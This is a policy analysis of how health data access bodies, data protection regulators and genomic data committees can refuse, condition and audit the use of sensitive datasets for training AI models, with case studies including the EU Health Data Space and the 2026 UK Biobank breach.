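The European Health Data Space, Regulation (EU) 2025/327, gives stewards their power by statute. Each member state must have at least one health data access body, which issues permits. Applicants request records from this body, which obtains them from hospitals and other holders and makes them available in a secure data environment. A&O Shearman's *European Health Data Space Regulation sets requirements for electronic health record systems* explains that industry can apply as well as universities and public agencies.

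Article 68 of the law sets out how the body decides on an application. The body checks that the purpose is on the permitted list, that the applicant needs the requested data and has suitable expertise, and that the applicant's safeguards can prevent misuse. It must also consider risks to defence, security and public order. If an application fails the requirements, the body must refuse it and give reasons. If the application meets them and those risks are sufficiently under control, the body *must* issue the permit.

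This gives access bodies a veto, but a narrow one. An access body could not refuse a developer only because it thought the developer reckless or wanted frontier training to slow down. It would have to connect its concern to the security clause or one of the listed criteria. The security clause is the closest thing in the regulation to a power to refuse on AI safety grounds, and no access body has yet had occasion to use it.

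The permitted purposes include public health, official statistics, policy-making, teaching, better care and scientific research related to health. Training and testing algorithms, including AI systems, count as part of that research if the work contributes to public health or to the quality and safety of care, and aims to benefit patients, health workers or health administrators. A company that wants to train a model to find tumours on scans should have little trouble qualifying. A frontier developer that wants to make its general-purpose assistant better at medicine has a weaker case, because it will use the same model for other purposes too. The access bodies will have to decide how much health benefit is enough.

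The regulation also bans some uses of the data outright. These include making decisions that harm the people in it, setting their insurance or credit terms, and advertising to them. The regulation also bans using the data to develop harmful products, including weapons, illegal drugs, tobacco and products designed to be addictive. The reference to weapons would cover an open attempt to train a model for biological attacks, but it is less clear whether it would cover a general model that could help with one.

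The regulation takes away some of hospitals' power to refuse, because they must supply data when a permit requires it. They can point out trade secrets and intellectual property, and the access body can then refuse access to protect these, according to Chambers' *Final EHDS Regulation Adopted*. A member state can also designate a "trusted" data holder, which assesses applications for its own data and proposes a decision, but the access body doesn't have to follow it. Patients keep more control because they can opt out at any time without giving a reason, but this doesn't affect permits already approved, so they can't leave a project that already has one.

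A developer could get around a refusal in two ways. It could make a deal directly with a hospital, within data protection law, because Article 1(8), in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)197*, leaves access by contract unaffected. It could also apply in another country. One application can cover several member states, but each access body makes its own decision and may consider another body's refusal without having to follow it.

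Access bodies can revoke the permit of a user that breaks the rules and stop the processing, according to Arthur Cox's *The European Health Data Space Regulation* (2025), and can shut the user out for up to five years. Fines go up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These limits double to €20 million or 4% for the worst breaches, such as using data for a banned purpose, taking personal data out of the secure environment or trying to identify people. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, 4% is €800 million, so even a one-in-ten chance of that fine is an expected penalty of €80 million. A company that never applied for a permit and trained on scraped medical text would not be liable for that fine.

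None of this is operating yet. The regulation came into force on 26 March 2025, but EU Monitor's *Regulation 2025/327* (2025) lists March 2027 as the first application date. Permits for most kinds of data begin in March 2029, and permits for genomic data and some other categories follow in March 2031. Countries outside the EU can take part from March 2035. Frontier models will probably have changed a great deal before an access body receives its first application to train one.

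### When data protection regulators step in

A data protection regulator can tell a company to stop using data the company already has, which trustees and permit authorities usually can't do. The regulator is not a data steward, because it holds no dataset and nobody applies to it for access.

The EU's main data protection law, the GDPR, requires a legal basis for any use of personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators, considers consent an unlikely basis for scraping because a scraper can't find and ask everyone. Its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), which were open for comment until 30 October, explain that developers usually rely on "legitimate interest" instead. To do so, a developer must have a lawful and clearly stated interest, need the personal data to pursue it, and show that people's rights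 don't outweigh it. The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) accepts the same basis for scraping but expects developers to meet several conditions, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *The ICO's consultation on generative AI*.

A developer makes this assessment itself and can start training without asking anyone, though the regulator may disagree later. This usually makes the GDPR a poor checkpoint, but it does apply to old copies, because a developer that trains on a dataset someone else scraped is responsible for its own use of it.

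Many large American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission often acts for the whole EU. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes the commission's supervision work as voluntary engagement meant to influence products before launch. Two cases from 2024 show what the commission could achieve by asking and by going to court.

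Meta planned to start training on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users in Europe on 26 June 2024. It paused the plan on 14 June at the Commission's request and went ahead on 27 May 2025, days after a German court declined to stop it. By then Meta had given users clearer notices, more time and an easier objection form, and had added filters and steps to remove identifying details. The Commission delayed Meta's use of this data by 11 months and changed which data Meta used, but it did not stop Meta from training models. In July 2024, during the pause, the company released Llama 3.1, its largest model until then.

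When Ireland's Data Protection Commission took X to the Irish High Court in August 2024, X had already used European users' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot made by its sister company xAI. X agreed to suspend its use of personal data from posts processed between 7 May and 1 August. It made the suspension permanent in September, which ended the case, though the Commission opened a wider inquiry into Grok's training in April 2025. The undertaking removed some data from future training, but xAI still released Grok-2 within a week of X's first promise.

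In July 2024, Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop training on Brazilians' personal data or pay 50,000 reais a day. Meta also suspended its generative AI tools in the country. The authority lifted the ban two months later, at the end of August, in return for a plan under which Meta would notify users, make it easier to object, and leave out the data of under-18s until the authority reached a final decision.

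In the UK, the ICO obtained promises from more companies but, as far as its public examples show, changed less about training. In *Generative AI developers, it's time to tell people* (Almond, 2024), the regulator had complained of a serious lack of transparency about training data. According to the ICO's *Millions of UK AI users* (2026), its later work with Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta included stopping some processing until the companies could meet their legal obligations. In 2025 it began to supervise 11 developers of large models, which it chose for their market share, use of riskier training data and likelihood of breaking the rules.

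On 8 October 2026 the ICO announced that ten of the eleven AI developers had made or promised data protection changes: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. The ICO paused this work with the eleventh, xAI, because it had opened a formal investigation (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). That investigation also covers X, and concerns the use of personal data and Grok's potential to produce harmful sexualised images (Poireault, 2026, *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*). The ICO is monitoring whether the ten keep their promises.

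The companies promised clearer information, better ways for people to use their rights, and tougher assessments of safeguards. The examples in Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* mostly concern paperwork. Anthropic rewrote its privacy policy for non-users to explain why it uses personal data at different stages of development. Apple promised to add its training purposes, safety measures and exclusion filters to its documents. These changes may help people object, which may lead companies to remove some data. Nothing in the announcement suggests that any company cancelled or delayed a training run.

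Regulators have been cautious, although the law could support much harsher action. The GDPR generally prohibits the use of sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. None of these fits model training neatly, as Jameson points out in *Mind the gap*, yet anyone who scrapes the web will collect some of this data. On a strict reading, a regulator could stop most large training runs that use European pages. The EDPB instead suggests that, case by case, a developer may escape the prohibition if it collected the sensitive data unintentionally, could not easily have known beforehand and takes steps to prevent its spread. The ICO concedes that current training practices make compliance difficult and is discussing the problem with the government.

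### Orders to delete a model

If a developer has already trained on data it had no right to use, deleting the dataset does not change the model. The EDPB accepts that personal data is hard to remove from a trained model. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) credits the EDPB for admitting this but objects that its demands on developers do not always reflect that difficulty.

The remaining option is to delete the whole model. The EDPB said in a December 2024 opinion that regulators could order this where it was proportionate. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer regulator, has already secured agreements to delete models in settlements. In 2021 Everalbum, which ran a photo app, agreed to delete face recognition models it had developed with users' photos. In 2022 the company formerly known as Weight Watchers agreed to delete models it had built on data collected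 from children without their parents' permission.

These were specialised models from companies that could carry on without them. Deleting a frontier model would destroy an enormous investment and cut off all its users, so a regulator or court would need strong grounds to consider it proportionate. In the *Bartz* settlement, Anthropic agreed to destroy its pirated book files but did not have to delete any models. Deletion also comes too late if the developer has already published the weights or used the model's answers to train another model.

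Companies abroad are harder to regulate, since those without offices, customers or assets in a country have little reason to obey its regulators. Clearview AI, an American firm, scraped billions of photographs of faces from the web. In 2022, regulators in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million and told it to delete their residents' data. The French regulator added €5.2 million the following year because Clearview had not complied.

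### Why most stewards have nothing to refuse

Most of the material in a pretraining dataset never passes through a steward, and copyright law often lets the developer use it. Since 2019, EU law has allowed anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for text and data mining, unless the rightsholder has reserved this right, which for online material must be done in a machine-readable form. Universities and other research organisations can mine works for scientific research even if the rightsholder objects. Japan has a broader exception. In the United States, developers rely on fair use, as Anthropic did successfully for the books it had bought.

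Copyright protects the way someone expresses information, not the facts. A publisher can sue over its textbook, but a registry can't claim copyright in its patients' blood test results. Even a rightsholder with a good claim may fail if the training happened in another country. In its English lawsuit against Stability AI, Getty Images dropped its claim about the training of an image model for lack of evidence that any of it took place in Britain. In 2025 the judge ruled that the model itself was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs, because it did not store them.

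The EDPB's draft guidelines would give website owners a little more power to refuse. Under them, developers should leave out sites that clearly oppose scraping, for example through robots.txt, a file listing the pages crawlers should avoid. But the guidelines concern personal data, and a site owner would still depend on a regulator to enforce them.

To give stewards the power to refuse, a legislature would have to regulate the use of data as well as access to it. The authorisation law that Chan and colleagues suggested would do this for scraped data. A narrower law could list certain hazardous biological datasets and require a permit to train on them, wherever the developer got its copy. That would close the gap in the European Health Data Space, where a developer needs a permit only if it gets the records from the access body.

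A government could also make the rule a condition of selling a model in its country. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting copyright reservations, and the EU intends this to apply wherever they train, as long as they offer the model in the EU. A similar rule could require proof that a steward had approved the use of any listed dataset. Developers would also have to keep training records that an inspector can check, because otherwise they could leave a dataset out of their paperwork. The rule would not cover a model that a company keeps for its own use abroad.

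### The case against stronger powers

Stronger powers to refuse would also stop useful work. Medical researchers often need records from several places, and each additional veto makes them less likely to get all the records they need. People who opt out may differ from those who stay, which makes the remaining data less reliable. Refusals can also help the companies that a steward would most like to restrain. Tarkowski and Warso argue that a shortage of good public data favours firms that own data or can buy it. A new rule on scraping would also favour the largest developers, because they already have years of web pages that a newcomer would lack.

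The other main objection is that developers elsewhere will carry on. If Britain required a steward's approval for web data, a company could train in Japan or the United States, and the burden would fall on British developers. Companies can also withdraw products, as Meta did in Brazil, which puts pressure on the regulator to settle.

Supporters can reply that developers want customers in large markets. China's DeepSeek and Canada's Cohere were among the ten companies that made promises to the ICO. But a new privacy notice is easy to write, so their cooperation is weak evidence that a developer would give up an important dataset to keep its British users, and the leverage formula suggests that many would not.

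It would be better to keep the steward's power narrow. A binding veto over new measurements of what makes viruses more dangerous would not affect most cancer research or nearly all web scraping. Foreign developers would gain an advantage only if they could get the same measurements, which might happen if a laboratory in another country repeated the experiment and published the results. Even a narrow veto would therefore require the main countries doing this research to adopt similar rules.

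## Reviewing a request to train a model

A steward that can refuse requests must still decide which ones to refuse. The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH), a non-profit that writes standards for sharing genetic data, says in its *Data Access Committee Review Standards Toolkit* that no standard operating procedures apply across data access committees. Two guidelines from 2026 give the access bodies of the European Health Data Space unusually detailed instructions, though these are expert advice, not law. *D6.3 Guideline for health data access bodies on the procedures and formats* (Juuti, Amorim and colleagues, 2026), led by Findata, the Finnish permit authority, goes through the application form question by question. *D5.2 Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on minimum categories and limitations* (Andacheh, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2026) explains which purposes the law allows.

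### The steps of a review

Staff first check that the application is complete. This clerical check includes confirming that the attachments open and the answers aren't random text. The applicant has four weeks to fill any gaps.

Reviewers then confirm who is applying. The European Health Data Space is open to applicants based in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). It accepts others only if their country gives EU applicants similar access or has joined the scheme's network (Knowledge Ecology International, 2026). An American developer could probably apply through a European subsidiary. Some stewards are stricter. University Health Network's *Policy for processing data access requests*, which covers a Canadian hospital group's genetic data, requires applicants to belong to an academic, non-profit or government research organisation, so a company applying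 alone would fail at this step. European reviewers also consider whether the applicant has ties to foreign governments or defence contractors and whether it has suitable expertise, which a short description is usually enough to show.

Next, the reviewers check the purpose of the request. In genetics, GA4GH explains, the committee compares it with the terms of the participants' consent. Someone who gave a sample for cancer research has not agreed to a study of intelligence. But most hospital records come from treating patients who never signed up for a study, so European access bodies compare the purpose with the list of those allowed by law.

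The law permits algorithm training only as part of health research, so Andacheh and colleagues treat a project as borderline if it mainly trains an existing AI system and does little research that would produce or confirm new knowledge. A frontier developer that wanted to add hospital records to its post-training would come close to this description. The developer could cite a study protocol, a research grant, ethics approval or peer review as evidence that its project is research, but Andacheh and colleagues admit it is unclear how far reviewers can judge whether a project is research without also judging its quality.

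Commercial motives do not disqualify an applicant. In one example, a drug company asks for prescribing data. If it wants to identify and market to hospitals where doctors seldom prescribe its products, the access body must refuse. If it wants to study treatment patterns to develop a new medicine, the access body can approve the request. Since the company and the data may be the same in both cases, reviewers depend heavily on what the applicant tells them.

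Reviewers also check whether the project needs all the requested data. A study may need each patient's disease group but not the exact subtype. Records from fewer patients, or anonymous totals, may be enough. If totals are enough, the access body refuses the individual records and offers the totals instead.

The applicant describes the benefits it expects, and reviewers weigh these against the risks to the people in the records and to public security. Some countries also require an ethics committee's approval. Reviewers look for signs of a banned use, such as setting insurance premiums, but Andacheh and colleagues expect most applicants with such plans not to reveal them. The access body may find out only through later monitoring or from the press, after the harm has happened. Andacheh and colleagues suggest that applicants sign a binding declaration, which would make it easier to punish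 those who lie but would not help reviewers detect them.

Finally, the access body approves the request, approves part of it or refuses it, normally within three months of receiving a complete application. It must give reasons for anything less than full approval, and a refused applicant has 28 days to appeal. It must also publish its decisions, including refusals and the reasons for them, within 30 working days, as the European Patients' Forum's *European Health Data Space implementation* (2026) points out. If a developer then took a refused request to another country, reviewers there could see why the first access body had refused it.

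The Forum, an umbrella organisation for patient groups, worries that pressure to issue permits faster will weaken ethical review. It also expects vague terms to lead to different decisions in different countries. Its German member has raised concerns about how Germany's access body defines the "scientific interest" that an applicant must show.

### How committees work in practice

Most of the evidence on how well committees carry out these steps comes from genetics. In *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data*, Lawson, Rahimzadeh and colleagues (2024) surveyed committee members anonymously between 2 March and 30 June 2022. They recruited from a GA4GH working group that three of them led, and searched online for other publicly funded genetic databases. Thirty-five members answered, only one of whom worked for a for-profit organisation. Twelve were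 in North America, twelve in Europe, five in Australia, New Zealand or the Pacific islands, and six in Asia, Africa or South America.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Datasets under management | Under 50: 29%; 50–500: 35%; over 500: 35% |
| Members on the committee | 2–4: 35%; 5–10: 45%; more than 10: 19% |
| Who reviews a request | Full committee: 37%; some members: 52%; one member: 11% |
| How the committee decides | Unanimously: 41%; by majority: 41%; chair decides: 15%; individual members decide: 3% |
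| New requests a month | Under 10: 57%; 11–100: 26%; over 100: 17% |
| Requests reviewed a month | Under 10: 65%; 11–100: 29%; over 100: 6% |
| Time to review a request | Under a week: 36%; one week: 6%; 2–3 weeks: 30%; 4–5 weeks: 21%; over 6 weeks: 6% |
| Common causes of delay | Incomplete applications: 71%; checking the researcher's identity: 34%; disagreement over the terms of use: 29%; checking the institution: 23% |
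| Consults the original consent form | Always: 19%; often: 44%; rarely: 25%; never: 12% |

Most committees had written procedures (82%), and 63% had terms of reference. But 71% of respondents said committee work was not in their job description, and only 6% spent most of their time on it. Six respondents said their committee received more than 100 new requests a month, but only two said theirs reviewed that many, so some committees may be falling behind. Half of respondents said demand was rising, and 41% said it was steady.

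The answers about consent forms matter most for a checkpoint. More than a third of respondents said their committee rarely or never looked at the original form, although checking requests against what participants agreed to is one of a committee's main jobs. Some committees may rely on a summary of the permitted uses instead. Software can match requests to such summaries, and 71% of respondents thought it would make reviews more consistent. However, 23% had no interest in letting it decide without a person.

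The percentages are rough because there were only 35 respondents. They may also make committees look better than they are, because people who join a working group on better standards probably take the job more seriously than most.

Many committees also have vague criteria. Shabani and colleagues found in 2015 that access rules often failed to define who counted as a qualified researcher or what research was acceptable. The division of work between access committees and ethics committees was also unclear. Access committees often leave ethical questions to the applicant's own institution, which may not know the dataset well. *Ethics practices associated with reusing health data* found that 31 patient registries said they had an access policy, but only 17 published detailed criteria and a procedure. At GHGA, the German genome archive, the organisation in charge of the data appoints the committee.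 This is usually the organisation that submitted the data, so it may have a conflict of interest if the applicant is a rival.

### Little evidence that review prevents harm

The International Cancer Genome Consortium began in 2008 with a plan to analyse 25,000 cancer genomes. In 2010 it opened an office to handle requests for its more sensitive data. Joly, Dove and colleagues reported on the office's first two years in *Data Sharing in the Post-Genomic World* (2012). Some of them worked with the office or the committee that supervised it.

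By 15 June 2012 the office had approved 19 projects and 123 users. It had rejected nobody, though it had sent some applications back because they were inaccurate or ambiguous. The last five new applications had taken seven days on average. Eighteen of the 19 projects did not require approval from a local ethics committee. The office relied mostly on what applicants said about ethics and computer security. It had stopped requiring a detailed security assessment and instead asked applicants to promise to follow good practice, but it kept the right to audit them.

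These figures measure the review process. Quick decisions are good for cancer researchers, but a record with no refusals is hard to interpret. The application form may have deterred unsuitable applicants, or the office may not have looked closely enough to notice them. Joly and colleagues concede that evidence on the frequency and severity of privacy breaches may not support the extra protection. They defend it as a precaution while health records are going digital and scientists are sharing more data.

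Other studies don't fill this gap. Shabani and colleagues knew of few violations of access agreements, most of which broke rules on publication. But they also found that committees did little to check on users after approval, which makes breaches less likely to be discovered. Lawson and colleagues reported workloads and delays, but no figures for refusals or misuse. None of these studies followed refused applicants to see what they did next, or compared misuse of similar datasets with and without a committee. Either method could help show whether review prevents harm.

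A committee can also be wrong about which data need protection. The cancer consortium at first published summary statistics about its genomes openly. Later research showed that someone who knew part of a person's genetic code could use such statistics to work out whether that person belonged to a particular group in a study. The consortium then put the statistics behind its access procedure, but anyone who had already downloaded them still had them. An AI developer might similarly find a dangerous use for data that a steward had released as harmless.

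### Different committees, different answers

Research ethics committees, which review studies before they begin, offer better evidence on consistency. The Health Research Authority oversees 67 of them in England and sometimes sends the same real application to many at once. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) analysed the minutes from two of these exercises. It added a third case, in which a research team sent its own trial to 12 committees without telling them it was comparing their decisions.

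| Study under review | Committees | Opinions | Average consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese herbal medicine for urinary infections | 15 | 9 provisional, 6 unfavourable | 0.23 |
| Sleeping boxes for newborn babies | 20 | 15 provisional, 5 unfavourable | 0.35 |
| Blood transfusion practices for premature babies | 12 | 9 favourable and 3 unfavourable, after correspondence | 0.32 |

A committee's consistency score is the share of its concerns that at least about half of the committees raised. Scores ranged from 0.14 to 0.6. In the herbal medicine exercise, only eight of the 130 different concerns were raised by more than half of the committees.

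The scores have some weaknesses. Trace and Kolstoe worked from minutes of uneven quality, and in the first two exercises the committees knew they were being compared and couldn't question the researchers. A committee also scores worse if it notices a serious problem that all the others missed. Some disagreements come from moral differences rather than carelessness. The three committees that turned down the transfusion trial all objected to enrolling babies unless their parents opted out, and reasonable people differ on whether that is acceptable.

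Ethics review decisions also vary between countries. *Methodological challenges in European ethics approvals for a genetic epidemiology study* describes an EU-funded study of the genetics of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. In three countries the decisions differed between local centres, and one country did not let any of its citizens take part. In a survey reported in *Ethics review of multi-centre trials in India*, only 21% of researchers and 31% of ethics committee members wanted to keep a separate ethics review for every site.

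Inconsistent decisions among stewards slow medical researchers, who often need approval from every site, but help a developer that can use any one of several similar archives. Suppose five hospital groups hold comparable records, and each has a 70% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all five refuse is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the developer has about an 83% chance of getting at least one archive. The decisions would be less independent if stewards used common criteria or routinely read each other's refusals.

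### Why the usual questions don't fit frontier models

Health committees mainly judge privacy, consent and scientific purpose. These criteria suit a cancer study, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose. A developer might truthfully write that it wants hospital records to improve its model's medical answers, and then sell the same model to insurers, advertisers and programmers. If an insurer uses the model to set a customer's premium, it is unclear whether anyone has used the hospital's data for a banned purpose.

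A dataset can also carry high privacy risk and low capability risk, or the reverse. A hospital archive contains a lot of private patient information, while hazardous measurements of a virus may contain no personal data. A committee that considered only privacy might spend months reviewing the archive but release the virus data on the day it was requested.

The security clause in the European law could cover dangerous AI abilities, but most of the questions that Juuti and colleagues suggest for applying it concern what the data could reveal, such as the location of a military base or the health of a political leader. A broader question is whether someone could repurpose the research for surveillance, profiling or activities that undermine public security. A reviewer could use that question to bring up the dangers of a new AI ability. Juuti and colleagues don't expect the access body to carry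 out a full security assessment, and advise it to refer worrying cases to the relevant national authority. To assess a frontier model, that authority would need its own AI experts.

Even experts would struggle to predict what one dataset adds to a model. The most direct test is to train two otherwise identical models, one with the data and one without, as O'Brien and colleagues did for sensitive biology in *Deep Ignorance*. A developer can afford this with small models. But in Maiwald and colleagues' experiments, removing viral proteins had a larger effect on larger models, so a steward that relied on small models might underestimate the data's effect on a frontier model.

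The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which controls access to many genetic datasets, handles the privacy part of this problem by treating a model like the data it was trained on. NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) classifies generative models trained on controlled human genetic data, and their weights, as derivatives of that data. Researchers may train such a model if NIH approves the use. They may share it only with collaborators who are also approved users, and they may not keep it after the project closes.

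NIH called the ban on sharing and keeping these models a temporary pause. According to NIH's *Comment Form* (2025), a public consultation on what should follow closed on 16 July 2025. A university team with a small model can follow the rule. A frontier developer could hardly agree to delete its main product when a research project ended, so for general-purpose models the rule amounts to a refusal. But the rule is meant to reduce the risk of exposing people's genetic data, and it would not restrict a model that had learned something dangerous from data about viruses.

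### What a steward would need from a developer

To judge a request on more than privacy, a steward would need to know a lot about the model as well as the data in the request.

The steward would need to know the data mixture, meaning what else the model will learn from and in what proportions, because a dataset that is harmless alone may be dangerous in combination with others. European applicants already have to list other data they plan to combine with the records they request. A frontier developer would probably object that its full list is a trade secret. The steward could accept broad categories, as long as an outside inspector checked the full list for hazardous collections.

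The details of the planned run also matter, including the model's size, the amount of computation, when in training the developer will add the data, and how many times the model will train on it. Models tend to memorise text that is repeated in training, so a small dataset used in post-training can carry a greater privacy risk than one would expect from its size.

The developer should describe the model's foreseeable uses as well as its intended ones. It should say whether it will publish the weights, let customers train the model further, or distil the model into others. Distillation could pass on what the model learned from the data to models the steward has never reviewed.

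The steward could start with tests of earlier models. The most useful tests would measure dangerous abilities and the tendency to reproduce training text in the developer's existing model most similar to the proposed one. The developer could also forecast the new model's results, and the steward could later compare the forecast with the actual results. People who don't work for the developer should run some of the tests.

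Finally, the steward would need to know how well the developer protects the weights, including who can copy them and who has tested the defences. The cancer consortium's office accepted a promise of good security from university researchers. A frontier model is a much more attractive target, and anyone who stole it would also get whatever training data it had memorised.

A steward has less expertise than the developer and could not verify most of this from a form, so it would need the right to inspect records and hire its own testers. Andacheh and colleagues put the burden on the applicant to prove that its purpose falls within its legal remit. A steward could apply the same rule and treat a refusal to disclose the data mixture or allow security testing as a mark against the developer.

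### A hospital archive and a general-purpose model

Suppose a developer asks a hospital group for 4 million discharge letters, the summaries that doctors write when patients go home. The developer wants to use them in post-training so that its next general-purpose model writes better medical summaries. The hospital group's steward is a committee that sets its own criteria and has a binding veto, whereas a European access body would have to follow the criteria set by law. The case and its figures are invented.

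The application comes from a small subsidiary that has no control over how its parent company trains models. The committee will not proceed until the parent also signs.

The hospital has told its patients that it may use their records for research to improve care. The developer's plan contains no research question, so the committee sends it back. The second version adds a study, designed with doctors, to test whether training on real letters reduces serious errors in summaries. This is research, but the developer still intends to sell the resulting model to anyone for any purpose. The committee consults a panel of patients, who accept a medical model but object to a general assistant.

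To test whether it needs 4 million letters, the developer trains small models on different amounts of data. Without any letters, 12% of the summaries contain a serious error. With 200,000 letters the figure is 6.5%, and with all 4 million it is 6.3%. The other 3.8 million letters would prevent only two more serious errors per thousand summaries, and the committee decides that this does not justify exposing the data of so many more patients.

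Training on the smaller set helps considerably, with 55 fewer serious errors per thousand summaries. Outside testers find no change in one small model's answers to questions about dangerous biology, which is unsurprising because discharge letters contain nothing about how to make a pathogen. However, they get the model to reproduce recognisable passages from three letters, so the committee's main concern is privacy.

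The committee's decision depends on facts like these:

| Question | Points to refusal | Points to conditions | Points to approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is applying? | The parent company won't sign or accept inspection | The parent signs, but contractors need access | The parent signs, and only named staff have access |
| Does the purpose match what the hospital told patients? | A general assistant for any customer | A separate medical model for hospitals | A study inside the hospital, after which the developer deletes the model |
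| Does the project need the data? | Invented letters work as well | A sample gives nearly all the benefit | The developer asks only for the sample |
| What harm could follow? | The model often repeats letters, or the developer will publish the weights | Leaks are rare and the developer may be able to prevent them | Outside testers find no leaks and no new dangerous ability |
| Is the model secure? | Many employees can copy the weights | The developer must fix known weaknesses first | Outside testers have found the security adequate |

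One fact in the refusal column can be enough for the committee to refuse a request if the developer will not change it. The committee refuses the original plan because of its purpose. If the developer proposes a separate medical model instead, the committee can approve the use of 200,000 letters, on condition that the model is trained in the hospital's secure data environment and passes an output check before it leaves. A study whose model never leaves the hospital could go ahead under the standard agreement if the other answers were also satisfactory.

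The committee then publishes its reasons, including the results for each number of letters, so that other hospitals can use them if the developer applies there next. Meanwhile, the developer trains its general-purpose model anyway, using published case reports and fictional letters it has paid doctors to write.

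## Setting conditions and checking that they are kept

The hospital committee in the last example could approve training a medical model on 200,000 discharge letters if the developer trained it inside the hospital's system and let someone check the model before it left. These conditions are little use unless the committee can tell when someone breaks them.

### Seven conditions and how a breach would show

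| Condition | How the steward could notice a breach | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Use for a named purpose only | Compare products and publications with the application | Uses that never become public |
| Training in an agreed place | Read the login and file-transfer records | A stranger using an approved person's account |
| Certain records left out | Check fingerprints of the training files, or plant records and see whether the model repeats them | Records that someone reworded first |
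| Outside tests before release | Compare the fingerprint of the tested weights with that of the released ones | Weaknesses the tests don't cover |
| No sharing of weights | Read access records and search public model sites | A private copy, or another model trained on this one's answers |
| Deletion at the end | Ask for a certificate and inspect storage | A forgotten backup |
| Audit on request | Look for gaps in the records, or a refusal to show them | Anything outside the auditors' sample |

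A fingerprint is a short code that software computes from a file. If anyone alters the file, the code changes. The steward can keep the fingerprint of the weights the testers examined without keeping the weights themselves. But this helps only if someone the steward trusts can recompute the fingerprint on the computers that run the released model.

UK Biobank (2026), a charity that holds health and genetic data on about 500,000 British volunteers, says its staff check whether researchers used the data for the approved purpose by comparing each project's publications and patents with the approved application. They also check that the authors include the researchers listed on the application. This works because academics want to publish, but a developer has no similar reason to reveal what it trained on.

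If training takes place in the steward's own secure data environment, the steward can check the location directly. For most other conditions it needs the developer's records, and a developer that breaks a condition on purpose is unlikely to record the breach.

### What NHS audits have found

In 2014 Nick Partridge, a director of the body that then managed England's health data, reviewed the 3,059 data releases its predecessor had made between 2005 and 2013. Accountants examined about a tenth of them in detail. Partridge found lapses in the controls meant to prevent improper use, including poor records of releases. He also reported that no patient had ever complained of a breach of confidentiality, which was weak reassurance because patients had no easy way to find out who held their records.

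Partridge recommended regular audits of how recipients use, store and delete data. NHS England now publishes these audits, and a typical one finds small faults. In January 2026 its auditors looked at a heartburn research programme run by the University of Cambridge and a Cambridge hospital trust. They rated the risk low and found one breach of the agreement. A contractor stored the data on Amazon's cloud but could show only Amazon's standard terms, because Amazon does not negotiate individual ones. A steward dealing with an AI developer might have the same problem with the developer's cloud provider.

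The Cambridge auditors worked from a sample and by video, so they saw little of the physical security. The most important question was whether anyone had used the data for something else, and on this the published report gives the recipients' own confirmation, as the Oxford audit did.

Follow-up can also be slow. In December 2024, NHS England audited Our Future Health, a large British research programme, and found that some staff had special system access that didn't expire automatically, so they could have kept that access after they stopped needing it. When NHS England checked again between June and August 2025, Our Future Health had reviewed these accounts by hand and found no misuse. It expected to finish automating the expiry by the end of the year. NHS England closed the finding although the automation was unfinished, and left open only a smaller point about a draft procedure for reporting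 incidents.

These audits do get organisations to fix things, but they are much less likely to catch a deliberate breach.

### The UK Biobank breach

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher emailed UK Biobank to say that someone was offering its data on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff reviewed more than 160 listings. Most offered help with analysis or statistics that anyone could download for free, but three appeared to offer the records of individual volunteers. One of the three described tables covering all 500,000 volunteers. Early news coverage, such as Hallam's *UK* (2026) for the broadcaster Deutsche Welle, also gave that figure.

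The tables included diagnosis codes. Times Higher Education's *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach* reports that the technology minister, Ian Murray, told Parliament the data could also include gender, age, month and year of birth, socioeconomic status, lifestyle habits and measurements from biological samples. The tables did not include names, addresses or NHS numbers. UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data through these listings, and knows of no case of anyone identifying a volunteer without that person's cooperation.

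The records had come out of UK Biobank's secure data environment, the Research Analysis Platform. Since August 2024 the platform had blocked downloads of the original data files, but it still let researchers download files they had made themselves so that they could take out their results. UK Biobank believes that the people responsible altered the volunteers' records and exported them as if they were results. UK Biobank had no output check to stop them, and the platform's operator looked for suspicious downloads only after they had happened.

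In two of the three cases, the hospital involved told UK Biobank that the culprit was not registered on the project and had used a registered researcher's account. One was a postgraduate and the other a temporary employee. The third case is still unclear. A screenshot in the listing showed identifiers from a Beijing hospital's project, but the dataset investigators later obtained had gone to a Shanghai hospital's project. UK Biobank couldn't independently verify most of what the hospitals told it.

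UK Biobank could trace the listings because it can match the coded identifiers in a dataset to the project that received them, and in one case it needed only a screenshot. An AI steward could mark each developer's copy in the same way, although the marks would be harder to find in the weights of a model trained on the data.

Detection worked much less well than tracing. UK Biobank already paid a company to watch the internet and the dark web for its data, but none of its monitoring picked up the listings. An outside risk expert concluded that UK Biobank might never have known about them without the anonymous email.

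UK Biobank banned the hospitals it held responsible and closed the platform to everyone on 23 April, cutting off analyses still running. It told 28,582 researchers that it expected to reopen in early May. The chief executive instead announced a phased return from September, at first with no downloads (Collins, 2026, *UKB-RAP*). Manual checks on a small number of outputs would follow later in the year, and automated checks by early 2027. The oversight committee's more detailed timetable schedules the automated system for the second quarter of 2027.

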